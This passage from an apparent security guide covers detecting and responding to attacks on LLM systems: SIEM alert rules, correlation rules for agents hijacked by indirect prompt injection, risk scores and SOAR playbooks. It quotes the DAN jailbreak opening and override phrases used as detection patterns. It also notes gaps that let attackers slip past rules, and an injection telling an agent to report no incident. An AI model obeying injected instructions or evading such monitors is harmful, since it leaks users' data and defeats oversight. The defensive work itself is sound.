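Linking accounts to a campaign is hard mainly because innocent users also act in groups. Students ask about the same homework, and a company's scripts send similar prompts from several accounts, so a campaign stands out only if it is more unusual than every innocent group that week. Suppose an innocent group that behaves exactly like the campaign appears in a share g of weeks, and the provider accepts false alarms in a share α of weeks. A detector that relies only on the questions can catch the campaign in at most α/g of weeks. If α is 1% and such a group appears one week in five, the limit is 5% of weeks.

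The detector can also flag customers who are evaluating a model. When a few accounts worked through a standard set of test questions, they triggered it in about 80% of weeks, as often as copiers did. Requests relayed from real users, as in the Moonshot case, may be impossible to detect from their content.

Similar content is more useful for adding accounts to a group that has already been linked. When Khilar supplied 30% of a campaign's accounts, which payment records might reveal in practice, the method found 96% to 100% of all the campaign's accounts, although it was also given the campaign's size. Campaigns that evaded every detector were also less useful to the copier, since small models trained on them gained at most 42% as much ability as a model trained on an easily detected campaign.

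### Who can join the evidence

A model provider can compare accounts across all its customers. A company that buys access sees only its own accounts, but it knows more about them because it knows each user's name and role. The hypothetical company could keep every employee's 30 most suspicious prompts from the past month and have a model judge each set once a day. One verdict per employee per day would produce far fewer false alerts than one per request, as the earlier calculation showed. The company could also check each alert against its sign-in and network logs, which the provider doesn't have.

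An attacker who splits the work between a company's assistant and a personal chatbot account leaves each operator with only half of the evidence. The people behind a network of more than 20 fake dating apps, which Anthropic found in April 2026, similarly used Claude for the conversations and other companies' models for pictures and suggested replies. Their instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary companion app, and the fraud was not visible in any single exchange. Anthropic shared its findings with the other AI companies, which is the only way to combine evidence split between providers.

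Linking accounts is also intrusive. Pramod and colleagues call a monitor "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions", and this is even more true of a monitor that compares unrelated users. In Brown and colleagues' design, a wrongly flagged conversation can stay in a cluster, where the second model rereads it each time someone else's request triggers a review. Metadata can be just as revealing as conversation text. Anthropic used it to trace accounts to individual researchers. A provider can limit the intrusion by storing text only for conversations above a suspicion threshold and only scores for the rest.

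Some customers pay for zero data retention, which means the provider doesn't keep their requests. Law firms and hospitals have good reasons to want this, but attackers want it too. Anthropic found a research platform that used such a service to hide the content of requests coming from regions Anthropic doesn't serve. A company with this arrangement cannot expect its provider to link requests from different days, so it has to keep its own records and link them itself.

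## Writing alert rules in the SIEM

The detectors described so far produce scores, verdicts and counts, but an analyst sees none of these until a rule in the SIEM turns them into an alert. Microsoft's *Enable AI-specific analytics rules for prompt injection detection* points out that a company can send every log from its AI systems to Sentinel, Microsoft's SIEM, and still get no alert about an injection if nobody has switched on the rules.

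Detector results first have to reach the SIEM as events. In experiments for Splunk's *LLM Security*, researchers ran logged prompts through a public injection classifier and wrote the results back into the SIEM, where a rule can search them like any other log.

*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* argues that a SIEM correlates events after they happen, whereas the sign of an attack on an agent is usually in the incoming prompt, before the agent does anything. Storing prompt scores as events partly addresses this. A rule that runs every ten minutes still can't stop an agent that finishes in 30 seconds, so blocking has to happen at the gateway or in the agent itself.

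### Four types of rule

| Type | When it fires | Example | Common problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | A count passes a limit within a set time | One user triggers a filter twice in an hour | Busy users pass the limit innocently |
| Sequence | Events happen in a set order | An AI program encodes data, then opens a network connection | One unlogged step breaks the sequence |
| Comparison with a baseline | Activity departs from its own history | An AI program contacts a new domain | Ordinary changes look new |
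| Correlation across sources | Records in different logs match on a shared field | A user fails both security checks and sign-ins | Mismatched identifiers return nothing |

Threshold rules are the easiest to write, but they work poorly for agents. Elastic has a rule that looks for unusually heavy use of one model, *AWS Bedrock High-Frequency Single-Model Inference API Probing*, but acknowledges that agents, chat applications and load tests "will exceed any fixed threshold".

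The sequence in the table comes from Elastic's rule *GenAI Process Performing Encoding/Chunking Prior to Network Activity*. Elastic justifies it by saying that legitimate AI programs rarely encode data before sending it. That is doubtful for coding agents, which have good reasons to compress files before uploading them.

Baseline rules usually need a list of exceptions, which creates gaps in detection. Elastic's *GenAI Process Connection to Unusual Domain*, a rule for Macs, ignores about a hundred familiar domains, including everything under `amazonaws.com` and `github.io`, where an attacker can also set up a server or a page. The rule counts general developer tools such as npx and yarn as AI programs, so it would also fire on programmers who aren't using AI.

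### Elastic's rule for repeated filter triggers

Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Guardrails Detected Multiple Violations by a Single User* (2024) is a threshold rule for Guardrails, Amazon's filter for models on Bedrock. Every ten minutes, the SIEM:

1. searches the last 60 minutes of model calls;
2. keeps the calls in which the filter recorded a violation;
3. counts them for each combination of user, model and cloud account;
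4. raises an alert for every count above one.

The alerts have medium severity and a risk score of 47. The rule's full name ends "Over a Session", but the query has no session field, so "session" here means the last hour.

At the hypothetical company's trigger rate of 0.5%, the rule would raise about two chance alerts a day if all 500 users sent their 20 daily requests within one hour, because each user would have a 0.45% chance of at least two triggers. If they spread their requests evenly over ten hours, the rule would raise about one chance alert every four days.

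If the 25 people in security and infrastructure produce half the triggers, as before, the one-hour case gives about seven alerts a day. Raising the limit to three triggers would cut that to about two.

The rule's runs overlap, so two triggers a minute apart appear in about six runs of the 60-minute search. One incident could therefore produce six alerts unless the SIEM suppresses repeats.

The company also has to check what the user field contains. If the gateway calls Bedrock under a single account, every employee may appear as the same user. The rule would then count the whole company's triggers together, about five an hour, and fire almost continuously during working hours.

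### Calls without guardrails and denied models

An attacker who bypasses the filter leaves no violations to count. Elastic's rule *AWS Bedrock Invocations without Guardrails Detected by a Single User* (2024) alerts when a user makes more than five calls in an hour with no guardrail attached. It suits a company that attaches a guardrail to every Bedrock call. A company that filters at its own gateway should leave the rule off, since any user who sent six requests in that time would trigger it.

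Elastic's rule *AWS Bedrock Detected Multiple Attempts to use Denied Models* (2024) alerts when Amazon refuses one user access to the same model more than three times. The cause might be a thief testing a stolen key or a badly configured program that keeps retrying. Elastic rates the rule high severity, with a risk score of 73, although an innocent cause is at least as likely here as for repeated filter triggers. Severity is therefore a poor guide to how likely an alert is to indicate an attack.

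The rule counts refusals for each model separately, so an intruder could try 20 forbidden models three times each, get 60 refusals and raise no alert. Counting the different models each user was denied access to would catch this without flagging a program that retries a single call.

Some alert rules don't need to count events. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Guardrail Deleted or Weakened* (2026) fires on a single entry in the cloud audit log. Its query checks only the name of the action, so it also fires when an engineer makes a guardrail stricter. The rule is still worth having because guardrails rarely change at most companies, and a weakened guardrail records fewer violations for the violation rule to count.

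### Microsoft's rules for Sentinel

singhabhi's article for Microsoft lists six rules for single sources and three correlations. Several of the queries do something different from their descriptions, and the same is true of one of Elastic's.

| Rule | Description | What the query does |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft: prompt injection | Three or more attempts in ten minutes from a similar address | Counts three or more in a day from the same address |
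| Microsoft: rate limits | A user blocked five or more times in ten minutes | Totals everyone's requests by the hour, then filters on a column it never created |
| Microsoft: application and platform alerts | Both flag the same user | Matches on the application, whoever the user was |
| Elastic: calls without guardrails | Several calls within one minute | Counts more than five in the whole hour it searches |

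The third row matters most, because Microsoft rates that correlation critical. The hypothetical assistant sets off its filter about five times an hour, so a single platform alert about it would match about five unrelated triggers, and the SOC would get critical alerts about people who had nothing to do with the attack. Adding the user to the match would fix this if both logs identify users the same way.

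Elastic's query creates one-minute periods but doesn't use them when counting. Another Elastic rule, *AWS Bedrock Detected Multiple Validation Exception Errors by a Single User*, does use them and fires on more than three errors in one minute. Fixed periods can still miss a burst of errors, since two just before the minute changes and two just after would not count as four.

singhabhi recommends starting with the rules for content violations and rate limits because they produce very few false positives. The content rule fires on three failed checks in a session within an hour. The same article gives 1% to 3% as the typical range for failed checks in production. If every user at the company sent 20 requests in one hour-long session, a failure rate of 1% would flag one innocent user every two days, but 3% would flag ten a day.

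Companies can also generate rules from simulated attacks. *From Attack Simulation to SIEM Rule* (2026) does this for a well-known jailbreak that begins "Ignore all previous instructions. You are DAN". The resulting rule searches for phrases including "ignore previous instructions", "DAN mode" and "grandmother". None of these three appears in the jailbreak's opening, where the word "all" interrupts the first phrase, so the rule would need to find a match elsewhere, such as in the model's answer. It would also fire on anyone who wanted help with a birthday card for their grandmother. Companies should replay the original attack against every new rule, however they wrote it.

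### Tags from MITRE ATLAS

Most of these rules carry tags from *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that the US non-profit MITRE updates regularly. Each tag is the number of a technique, such as AML.T0051 for prompt injection, AML.T0054 for jailbreaking or AML.T0086 for stealing data through an agent's tools. A SOC can use the tags to list the techniques it has no rule for, and to choose a playbook when an alert arrives.

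A rule's tags describe what its author meant to catch, which may not be what happened. Elastic tags its violation rule as both prompt injection and jailbreaking, but the filter that triggers it also blocks hate speech and any subject the company has banned, so an analyst who trusted the tags could mistake an offensive joke for an attack.

Tags also go out of date. Elastic's rule for denied models has the tag AML.T0015, which MITRE now applies only to attacks on predictive AI, such as fooling a malware detector. ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of general cyberattacks, has changed too. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the April version split the category "Defense Evasion" in two, but the guardrail rule Elastic published five weeks later still used the old name. In October, MITRE added techniques involving AI to ATT&CK, so some rules will need tags from both catalogues.

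Some of Elastic's rules shorten the technique ID, as in "T0051", and others use the full form, such as "AML.T0072". A search for only one form would miss rules and understate the SOC's coverage.

### A correlation across three logs

Suppose an agent reads a document from outside the company, calls a tool it has not used before and then connects to an unfamiliar address. Each step is common by itself. In that order, they fit an indirect injection that steals data. A rule for the sequence could look like this:

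```
every 5 minutes, for each trace active in the last hour:

    A = earliest tool call in the trace that returned
        a document from outside the company

    B = earliest tool call after A
        where B.tool is not in
            tools_used(agent_id, 30 days before A)

    C = earliest network connection within 15 minutes after B
        where C.process_id = B.process_id
        and C.domain is not in
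            domains_contacted(agent_id, 30 days before A)

    if A, B and C all exist and the trace has no open alert:
        raise alert
            severity: high
            tags:     AML.T0051.001, AML.T0053, AML.T0086
            include:  user_id, agent_id, trace_id, A, B, C
```

The rule combines three of the four types because it checks the order of events, compares two of them with a baseline and joins separate logs. The 30-day histories end before A because the suspicious call itself would otherwise make the tool look familiar. The first two tags stand for indirect injection and misuse of an agent's tools.

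The application has to record whether each document came from outside, a field missing from the earlier sample event. The network log has no trace identifier, so the rule matches on the process. If the tool runs on a separate server, the connection leaves from that server, so the rule needs its network log and some way to match the connection to the tool call.

The rule would miss the invoice theft in the earlier mail example if the assistant regularly forwards mail, because forwarding would not be new to it. It would also produce many false alerts whenever the company adds a tool, because every agent's first call to that tool would satisfy B. The company can switch off B for that tool for a few days, but the rule would then miss an attack that uses the tool.

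### What combining signals gains

Suppose the new tool (B) appears in 80% of attacks and 5% of harmless requests, and the unfamiliar address (C) in 70% and 2%. With 10,000 requests a day and one attack per 1,000, the choice of rule makes a large difference:

| Alert when the log shows | Recall | False-positive rate | Real alerts per day | False alerts per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
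| A new tool | 0.80 | 5% | 8 | 500 | 1.6% |
| An unfamiliar address | 0.70 | 2% | 7 | 200 | 3.4% |
| Either | 0.94 | 6.9% | 9.4 | 689 | 1.3% |
| Both | 0.56 | 0.1% | 5.6 | 10 | 36% |

Requiring both signals, instead of the address alone, loses a fifth of the real alerts and removes 95% of the false ones. Recall falls from 0.7 to 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, and the false-positive rate falls from 0.02 to 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001.

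Multiplying the rates assumes that the two signals are independent, both among attacks and among harmless requests. This is less likely to hold for harmless requests, because a new tool often connects to a new server and so triggers both signals. If half of the harmless requests with an unfamiliar address also involve a new tool, the rule would produce 100 false alerts a day instead of ten, and precision would be 5%. If all of them do, precision would be 2.7%, which is worse than using the address alone.

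The company can measure the overlap in shadow mode. About ten requests a day would show both signals by chance, so 100 would mean that the signals mostly record the same event. Pairing the new-tool signal with one that has a different innocent cause, such as a high injection score on the document the agent had just read, would work better.

One rule in Elastic (2026) takes any alert from Elastic's endpoint security product and rates it critical if an AI assistant started the suspicious program. How much this condition helps depends heavily on the company. It is a useful extra signal where few people run such assistants. But if developers use coding agents all day and 60% of the false endpoint alerts on their machines come from those agents, the condition removes only 40% of the false alerts.

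Requiring both signals also makes evasion easier, because an attacker who avoids either one avoids the alert. The rules therefore need to give some weight to weaker combinations too.

### Risk scores that add up

A risk score adds points for each signal and raises an alert when the total for a user or agent passes a limit. A principled way to set the points is to take the base-2 logarithm of how many times more common the signal is in attacks than in harmless activity. The new tool is 16 times as common in attacks (0.8/0.05), which gives 4 points. The unfamiliar address is 35 times as common, which gives about 5. If one request in 1,000 is an attack, a request that scores 10 points is about as likely to be an attack as not. The two signals together give 9 points, which is consistent with the 36% precision above.

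The published scores don't work this way. Elastic's rules use 21 for low severity, 47 for medium, 73 for high and 99 for critical. *AWS Bedrock Guardrails Detected Multiple Policy Violations Within a Single Blocked Request* (2024), for example, scores 21. A company that added these numbers would rank a user with five low alerts above a user with one critical alert.

The company can't simply add up points over a day if it set them from how often each signal appears per request. An innocent user who makes 20 requests has a 64% chance of showing the first signal at least once and a 33% chance of showing the second. About 107 of the 500 users would show both and collect nine points each day. The company has to measure how often each signal appears in a full day of an innocent user's activity and set the points from that, which would make them much lower for both signals.

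The same signal should also count only once per period, because repeats from one user are not independent evidence.

Totals for agents need even more care. If all 500 employees use the same assistant, its score includes everyone's innocent signals and is always at the top of the list. Scoring each combination of agent and user avoids this.

Anthropic has given a risk score from 0 to 100 to each account it identified as misusing its models. These scores rank known offenders, which is easier than finding a few attackers among hundreds of innocent employees.

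### Duplicates and a daily alert budget

As with the anomaly model, the company can tune its rules to produce only as many alerts as its analysts can read. If the SOC has six hours a day for alerts about the AI assistant and each takes 15 minutes, its analysts can read 24 a day.

In the example above, the rule that requires both signals would produce about 16 alerts a day. Alerting on the address alone would produce 207, which would take 52 hours to read. It would find 1.4 more attacks a day than the two-signal rule, with 34 hours of added work for each extra attack. The address signal is better used to add points to the risk score, which takes no reading time until other evidence appears.

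Of the remaining eight places, about two could go to the violation rule with a limit of three triggers, and some to rare events such as a deleted guardrail. The rest should stay free for busy days. Setting the limits so that an average day fits the budget works better than cutting off the list at 24, because with a cutoff, attackers could act in the afternoon and their alerts would go unread.

Microsoft advises enabling every built-in rule that is relevant to a company's AI systems. Enabling them all at once would make it hard to tell which rule was using up the alert budget. Running each rule in shadow mode for a week or two first shows how many alerts it produces a day. Elastic labels some rules with their expected noise. Its rule for new domains is labelled "Noise: Medium", and its *Connection to Common Large Language Model Endpoints* rule is labelled "Noise: High".

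The SIEM can keep a single open alert for each user and rule and update its count, so that one incident doesn't produce several alerts. Grouping too broadly is dangerous, however. If the SIEM grouped everything by agent, a real hijack of the company's assistant could be added to an open alert about somebody's harmless mistake, and analysts could miss it.

Attackers may also try to use up analysts' time by flooding a system with junk that has to be reviewed, which MITRE lists as AML.T0046. MITRE rates this technique as feasible, the lowest rating in its catalogue. Grouping alerts by user stops an attacker with one account from filling the list, but an attacker with hundreds of accounts could still fill it. The version of Elastic's violation rule that gives a figure creates at most 100 alerts per run. Its query puts the users with the most violations first, so when the list is full, an attacker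 with only two would probably be left out.

### What the analyst needs to see

According to Microsoft (2026), investigators of AI incidents should look first at who used the system, when and through which service, then at what the system accessed, and only then at the detection signals. An alert can present this information in the same order.

Elastic's violation rule returns only the user, the model, the account and the count. But to follow Elastic's investigation instructions, the analyst also has to check the time of day, the user's other alerts from the past 48 hours, the prompts and answers from the past 24 hours, and whether the user was testing a new model or policy. The analyst needs this information for every alert, including the false ones, so having the SIEM collect it in advance saves time.

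For the correlation above, a useful alert might contain:

| Part of the alert | Example |
|---|---|
| Who and when | User u-8f3a21 in finance, through `office-assistant`, 10:02 to 10:04 |
| What the agent accessed | A supplier's PDF, then 38 files from the payroll folder |
| Why the rule fired | First use of `http_post` in 30 days; first connection to this domain |
| Amount sent | 4 MB |
| Likely innocent causes | No new tools this week; no other user has contacted the domain |
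| Other alerts in 48 hours | One sign-in from a new address |
| Past results | 7 of this rule's last 20 alerts were real |
| Evidence | Links to the trace and to the stored text |

In an alert, a link to the stored conversation is better than a copy of its text, because the alert may reach people who aren't allowed to read the conversation. A link also helps keep prompt injections in the log away from any AI assistant that sorts the alerts. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) describes a system that screens log content for injections before its model reads it.

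The line on past results requires analysts to record a verdict each time they close an alert. These verdicts are also the only direct measurement of a rule's precision on the company's own traffic. If a rule produces 60 false alerts in a row, its precision is probably below 5%, and the company should tighten the rule or have it only add points to the risk score.

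## Automating the response with SOAR

An alert does not stop an attack by itself. The hijacked assistant in the earlier mail example could find and forward the invoices within a minute, but an analyst needs about 15 minutes to review an alert. A SOAR system can respond within seconds, but it responds to false alerts just as fast, so the company must decide which steps the system may take alone.

### Responses in order of disruption

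| Response | Who bears the cost of a mistake | Can the company undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Add context and open a case | An analyst, for a few minutes | There is nothing to undo |
| Slow the user's or agent's requests | One user, who waits longer | Yes, at once |
| Require a person's approval for risky tools | One user, who has to confirm each call | Yes, at once |
| End the session | One user, who may lose unfinished work | Partly; the user can start again |
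| Revoke the agent's credentials | Everyone whose work depends on them | Yes, with new credentials, but staff have to rerun failed jobs |
| Suspend the user's account | One employee, who loses email and everything else | Yes, apart from the lost hours |
| Disable the application | All 500 employees | Yes, apart from the lost hours |

The order depends partly on how the company issues credentials. If the assistant uses one credential for everybody, revoking it stops work for the whole company, which is worse than suspending one account. If each session has its own short-lived token, revoking that token affects one person.

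The mildest effective response also depends on the attack. In the CrowdStrike case, a limit of 60 requests a minute would have let through about 120 requests in two minutes instead of nearly 200,000. That limit would not stop a hijacked agent that needs only two calls. Holding the agent's outgoing messages for ten minutes would be more useful.

Undoing a response restores access but doesn't repair the attacker's damage. Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026), in *AIR*, tested a system that has AI agents detect and repair damage they have just caused. They treated the damage as irreversible in 18 of the 25 categories of risky task they gave a coding agent, for example because the agent had posted a sensitive file online. A mild response within seconds can therefore prevent more harm than a drastic one an hour later.

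### When to automate a step

Suppose that acting on a false alert costs C and acting on a real one avoids a loss of L. If a share p of the alerts are real, acting gains pL per alert on average and costs (1−p)C. The gain is larger when pL > (1−p)C, which gives a rule for automating a step:

act automatically when precision > C / (C + L)

In a hypothetical example, a hijacked assistant is about to leak files, which would cost the company $5,000. Pausing the session wastes $50 of an employee's time if the alert is false, so automating the pause saves money when the alert's precision exceeds 50/5,050, or about 1%. Revoking a credential that a whole department relies on costs $2,000 if the alert is false, so precision has to exceed 2,000/7,000, or about 29%.

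The earlier detector, with 8% precision, would therefore justify pausing sessions but not revoking the credential. The rule that combines a new tool with an unfamiliar address has 36% precision, which would justify both actions, unless its two signals overlap so much that precision falls to 5%.

L, the loss avoided by acting now instead of waiting for an analyst, is easy to overstate. If the agent has already sent the files, suspending the account may save nothing. Acting on a real alert also disrupts people. If revoking the credential costs $2,000 whether or not the attack is real, the net saving from stopping a real attack is only $3,000, and the threshold rises to 40%.

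The formula also leaves out the effect of repeated mistakes. At 109 alerts a day, the 8% detector would avoid $45,000 in losses but pause about 100 innocent sessions, at a cost of $5,000. Those pauses would interrupt up to a fifth of the staff every day, and employees would soon press the company to turn the automatic step off.

*An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues, 2026) takes a more cautious approach for AI agents in a bank's SOC, sending every high-impact, irreversible or low-confidence action to a person. In its example, an agent is 71% confident that an email asking for a €184,000 transfer is an impersonation. The design requires human review, even though the recommended actions, holding the payment and drafting a report to the regulator, are both reversible. If a wrongful hold cost €2,000, the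 formula would justify an automatic hold at a precision of about 1%. It would be better to hold the payment at once and have a person review it afterwards.

### Agent speed and human review

Xiao and colleagues' coding agent took about 10 seconds on average to carry out a task that led to an incident, so it could carry out nearly 90 more in the 15 minutes that an analyst spends on one alert. Their automatic check took 7 to 12 seconds, depending on the type of agent, and the repair took another 11 to 26 seconds.

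Even this is too slow to prevent the first harmful action, because the check runs after each step and most of the coding tasks took only one or two steps. The design is also weak against hijacks because the agent itself judges whether it has caused an incident. An agent can catch its own mistakes this way, but an injection could include an instruction to report no incident, so the check needs to run outside the agent to catch a hijack.

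Checking risky calls before they run solves the timing problem. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, the security product Defender allows or blocks each tool call before the agent makes it (Microsoft, 2026). *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026), the joint guidance that CISA released in May, recommends human approval for actions where mistakes could do serious damage, such as deleting critical records or sending data out of the network. It says the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

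The choice of approver greatly affects how long approvals take. If 200 of the company's 10,000 daily requests include a risky call, and the employee who made each request takes 20 seconds to confirm it, approvals take 67 minutes a day across the company. If an analyst spent 15 minutes on each, they would take 50 hours. The employee is also a good judge, since someone who asked for a summary of three emails knows that it shouldn't involve sending twelve invoices to a stranger. But people who confirm many harmless calls stop reading the approval requests, and their approval is useless if an attacker controls their account. When the account has just signed in from a new address, the approval request should go to the employee's phone.

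For calls that nobody classed as risky in advance, an automatic pause gives the analyst time to decide. The employee then has to wait perhaps 15 minutes, or until the next morning if no analyst is on duty.

### A playbook for a suspected hijack

Suppose the earlier correlation rule fires because the assistant read a supplier's PDF, used a new tool and connected to an unfamiliar address. The SOAR system takes the first four steps by itself, within seconds:

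1. Pause the session and freeze its queued tool calls, without deleting anything.
2. Copy the evidence to a store that the agent's account cannot change. This includes the trace, the full prompts and answers, the documents the agent read, its stored memory, and the versions of the model, filter and system instructions.
3. Revoke the session's token and block the unfamiliar address for every agent.
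4. Open a case and message the employee through a channel other than the assistant.

People take the remaining steps:

5. An analyst reads the trace and asks the employee whether they wanted these calls. If they did, the analyst restores the session, unblocks the address and records a false alarm.
6. If they didn't, the analyst searches the logs for other sessions that read the same document, used a memory the hijacked session wrote, or contacted the same address.
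7. The analyst removes the document from the assistant's search index and deletes every memory that an affected session wrote after reading it. The company also replaces any password or key that the agent saw.
8. An engineer reruns the original request in a test environment, with the planted document and dummy data, to check that the fix works.
9. The company restores access in stages and turns the incident into a filter rule and a test.

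The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, recommends making forensic copies before containing an attack in its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025). But an agent that keeps running during the copying could finish the attack. Pausing the agent first prevents this without destroying evidence. The coalition also advises keeping the model's raw answers, because investigators may get a different answer if they replay the same prompt later.

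How the analyst cleans the memory in step 7 depends on the log. If the system recorded where each memory came from, the analyst can delete the ones that followed the PDF. Otherwise, it is safest to restore a copy of the memory from before the agent read the PDF, which also discards anything legitimate the agent has learned since. Fatouros and colleagues require a person to review certain lasting changes to memory before the system saves them. This would reduce the cleaning but add work every day.

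*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) warns that a superficial search for other targets can let an incident continue elsewhere unnoticed. In step 6, searching by the document's hash finds only exact copies. An attacker could send each employee a slightly different PDF, so the analyst should also search for similar text and for the outside address. If 40 sessions read the document, the analyst should start with those that then sent data out or wrote to memory.

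If payroll data has left the company, EU data protection law generally gives the company 72 hours from discovering the breach to notify the regulator, so its lawyers need to hear about the breach at step 6, before the cleaning is complete.

The coalition's sample playbooks need work before a company can use them. The one for prompt injection suspends the session if the injection came from the user. If it came from a retrieved document, the playbook filters or re-scores the document and alerts the SOC, but never pauses the agent that has already read it. The coalition presents the samples alongside CACAO, an open format that lets different SOAR products run the same playbook. But the prompt-injection sample uses a step type called "decision", which the coalition's own summary of CACAO doesn't list. A SOAR product that follows the format strictly would probably reject the playbook.

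### The playbook within NIST's guidance

Nelson and colleagues wrote Revision 3 of SP 800-61, the incident response guide from the US standards agency NIST. The 2012 revision described incident response as a cycle of four phases, from preparation to a review after the incident, which suited a time when incidents were fairly rare and usually over in a day or two. Revision 3 instead organises incident response around the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and makes improvement part of each one.

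| Function | In the company's AI deployment |
|---|---|
| Govern | Decide in advance who may disable the assistant |
| Identify | List the agents with their tools and credentials; collect lessons from incidents |
| Protect | Limit what each agent can reach |
| Detect | Maintain baselines and alert rules |
| Respond | Pause, preserve, contain, investigate and clean (steps 1 to 7) |
| Recover | Test the fix and restore access (steps 8 and 9) |

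Nelson and colleagues suggest considering automatic containment, but recommend that staff always be able to choose containment measures manually. A SOAR system therefore needs a manual override, and someone on duty needs the authority to use it at any hour. They also suggest deciding how long each measure should last. For example, a block on an unfamiliar address could expire after a day unless an analyst renews it, so that forgotten blocks don't build up.

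Some organisations move an attacker into an isolated environment to watch what they do. A company could do this with a hijacked agent by replacing its tools with dummies. Nelson and colleagues warn that delaying containment can be dangerous and advise consulting lawyers first. For most companies, the copied trace holds enough evidence.

Revision 3 leaves out step-by-step instructions because techniques change too quickly for a single document. A company can use it to check a playbook for missing parts, but has to find AI-specific steps elsewhere.

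### Lockouts that attackers provoke

If a playbook automatically suspends any user whose session contains an injection, an attacker who knows this can use it to lock out employees. The attacker emails a crude injection to all 500 employees, and everyone who asks the assistant to summarise their mail is suspended. At $2,000 per suspended account, one email could cost the company up to $1 million, even if the filter blocked every injection.

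Every alert in this example is real, so the rule's precision is 100%. The mistake is in L, because suspending the people who received the email avoids no loss. With L at zero, the formula never justifies acting. The playbook should act against the source of the attack, which here is the email. Suspending an account makes sense when signs suggest that someone else controls it, such as a sign-in from an unfamiliar address followed by unusual requests.

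A cap on automatic actions limits the damage from tricks that nobody foresaw. For example, after pausing ten sessions in an hour, the playbook could stop pausing and call an analyst. An attacker might use ten decoys to trigger the cap before the real attack, so the system should still require approval for risky tools after the cap is reached. That restriction is mild enough to apply to everyone.

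Microsoft lets customers exclude accounts, devices and network addresses from Defender's automatic containment. An exclusion suits the account that runs payroll, because suspending it would itself cause an emergency. Attackers who learn of an exclusion will prefer that account, so alerts about it should go straight to a person. The SOAR system's operators also need an emergency account that the system can't suspend, or a false alarm could lock out the only people able to correct it.

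### From confirmed incidents to filter rules

A confirmed hijack gives the company an example of text that got past its filter. Swanda, Chang and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model Attacks* how the network company Cisco turns new attacks into protection. They argue that attackers can get past any filter under some conditions, so updating quickly matters more than having the best detector on any one day.

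Cisco's system collects reports of new attacks every night and ranks them by a priority score:

P = (T + 0.5M + S + 0.5E) / 3

T is the priority of the technique, M the priority of the models it affects, and S the credibility of the source. E reflects how easy the attack is to use and whether defenders have the means to detect it. Scores run from 0 to 5. If an attack has T = 5, M = 3 and E = 4, and the company has seen it succeed in its own logs (S = 5), its priority is 4.5. If the only source were a research preprint (S = 2), the priority would be 3.5.

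An analyst then writes a signature, a text pattern that matches the attack. Signatures are quick to release and have predictable effects, so they help catch the attack while engineers retrain the machine-learning filter, which takes longer. Before release, Cisco runs each new signature on its stored prompts and compares what the old and new sets of signatures flag. It then tests the complete filter on a large collection of prompts and releases the signature to customers gradually. Earlier versions stay available, so the operator can switch back immediately.

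The hypothetical company could do the same on a smaller scale with the few weeks of text it keeps. Suppose it stores 200,000 requests and the hijack used the phrase "send the files to the address below". If a signature for the whole phrase matches 40 harmless requests, it would add two false triggers a day. A signature for only "send the files to" might match 1,000, adding 50 a day and doubling the filter's usual count.

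Generating the rules automatically is faster but riskier. Xiao and colleagues' system wrote a new rule within 36 to 94 seconds of an incident, and in over 95% of cases the rule would have stopped the same incident from recurring. But the attacker controls the text a system would write the rule from, so an injection that copied the company's standard invoice wording could produce a rule that blocks real invoices. Even without an attacker, some of the incident rules a language model wrote in Xiao and colleagues' tests were too narrow to catch similar cases or broad enough to raise false alarms. At Cisco, people write the signatures, and a company that generates rules automatically should at least have a person approve them.

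The retrained filter needs more testing, because its behaviour can change in unexpected ways. Cisco tests it for days to weeks, including a period in shadow mode, and decides whether to release it based on changes in the false-positive rate, recall and the share of requests flagged. Swanda and colleagues point out that the labels on harmless prompts must be very accurate, because if reviewers mislabel 1% of them, nobody can confirm a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

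*SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, recommends turning each incident into a regression test that engineers rerun whenever the system changes. The test should include reworded versions of the attack, since a signature may catch only the original.

### Evidence from the field

There is little field evidence on automated response to AI incidents. Swanda and colleagues say Cisco's system has been validated in production, but give no figures for recall, false positives or the time from a new attack to a working signature. Fatouros and colleagues do not claim to have validated their design in production.

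Microsoft has more experience with ordinary accounts and devices than with agents. It has extended automatic containment to threats that Defender finds in logs from other companies' products, including Amazon's cloud and the sign-in service Okta. For agents, it gives three scenarios that illustrate the kind of tool call its checks can stop, but not how often they would stop legitimate work. *AI Security Priorities* (July 2026), a research agenda, lists incident response playbooks for AI among the work organisations could still do and ranks them third for cost-effectiveness.

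In laboratory tests, Xiao and colleagues' system detected more than 90% of incidents and raised no false alarms on 85 safe tasks. With so few tasks, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.5%, which would mean 350 wrongful interventions a day at the hypothetical company. The agent also failed to complete 27 of the 35 safe browser tasks for unrelated reasons, so the test for false alarms was weaker than the total of 85 implies. The checks made safe tasks take about 40% longer.

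The available details of the real cases described earlier mostly concern what people did. Cline took eight hours to respond, and a faster response could have prevented many downloads of the altered package. Suspending accounts does little against attackers who have many spares, like the model copiers that Anthropic banned. Neither case shows how many innocent users an automatic response would have locked out, so each company has to measure that on its own traffic.

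### Rolling out and testing the playbook

| Stage | What the playbook does | What the company needs before moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Records what it would have done | A first estimate of precision and recall |
| Alerts only | Opens cases with context for analysts | Precision clearly above the threshold for a pause |
| Reversible actions | Slows requests, requires approvals, pauses sessions | Few wrongful pauses and quick restoration |
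| Stronger actions | Revokes credentials and suspends accounts | Precision clearly above the threshold for each action |

*AgentSOC* (2026), a design for automating SOC work, similarly starts its playbooks in a dry run that records each action and provides a way to reverse it. Microsoft tests its own detectors in audit mode before releasing them gradually. Alshammari and Alsaleh's proposed rollout starts blocking requests in its fourth week, but the results are a better basis than a fixed schedule for deciding when to start.

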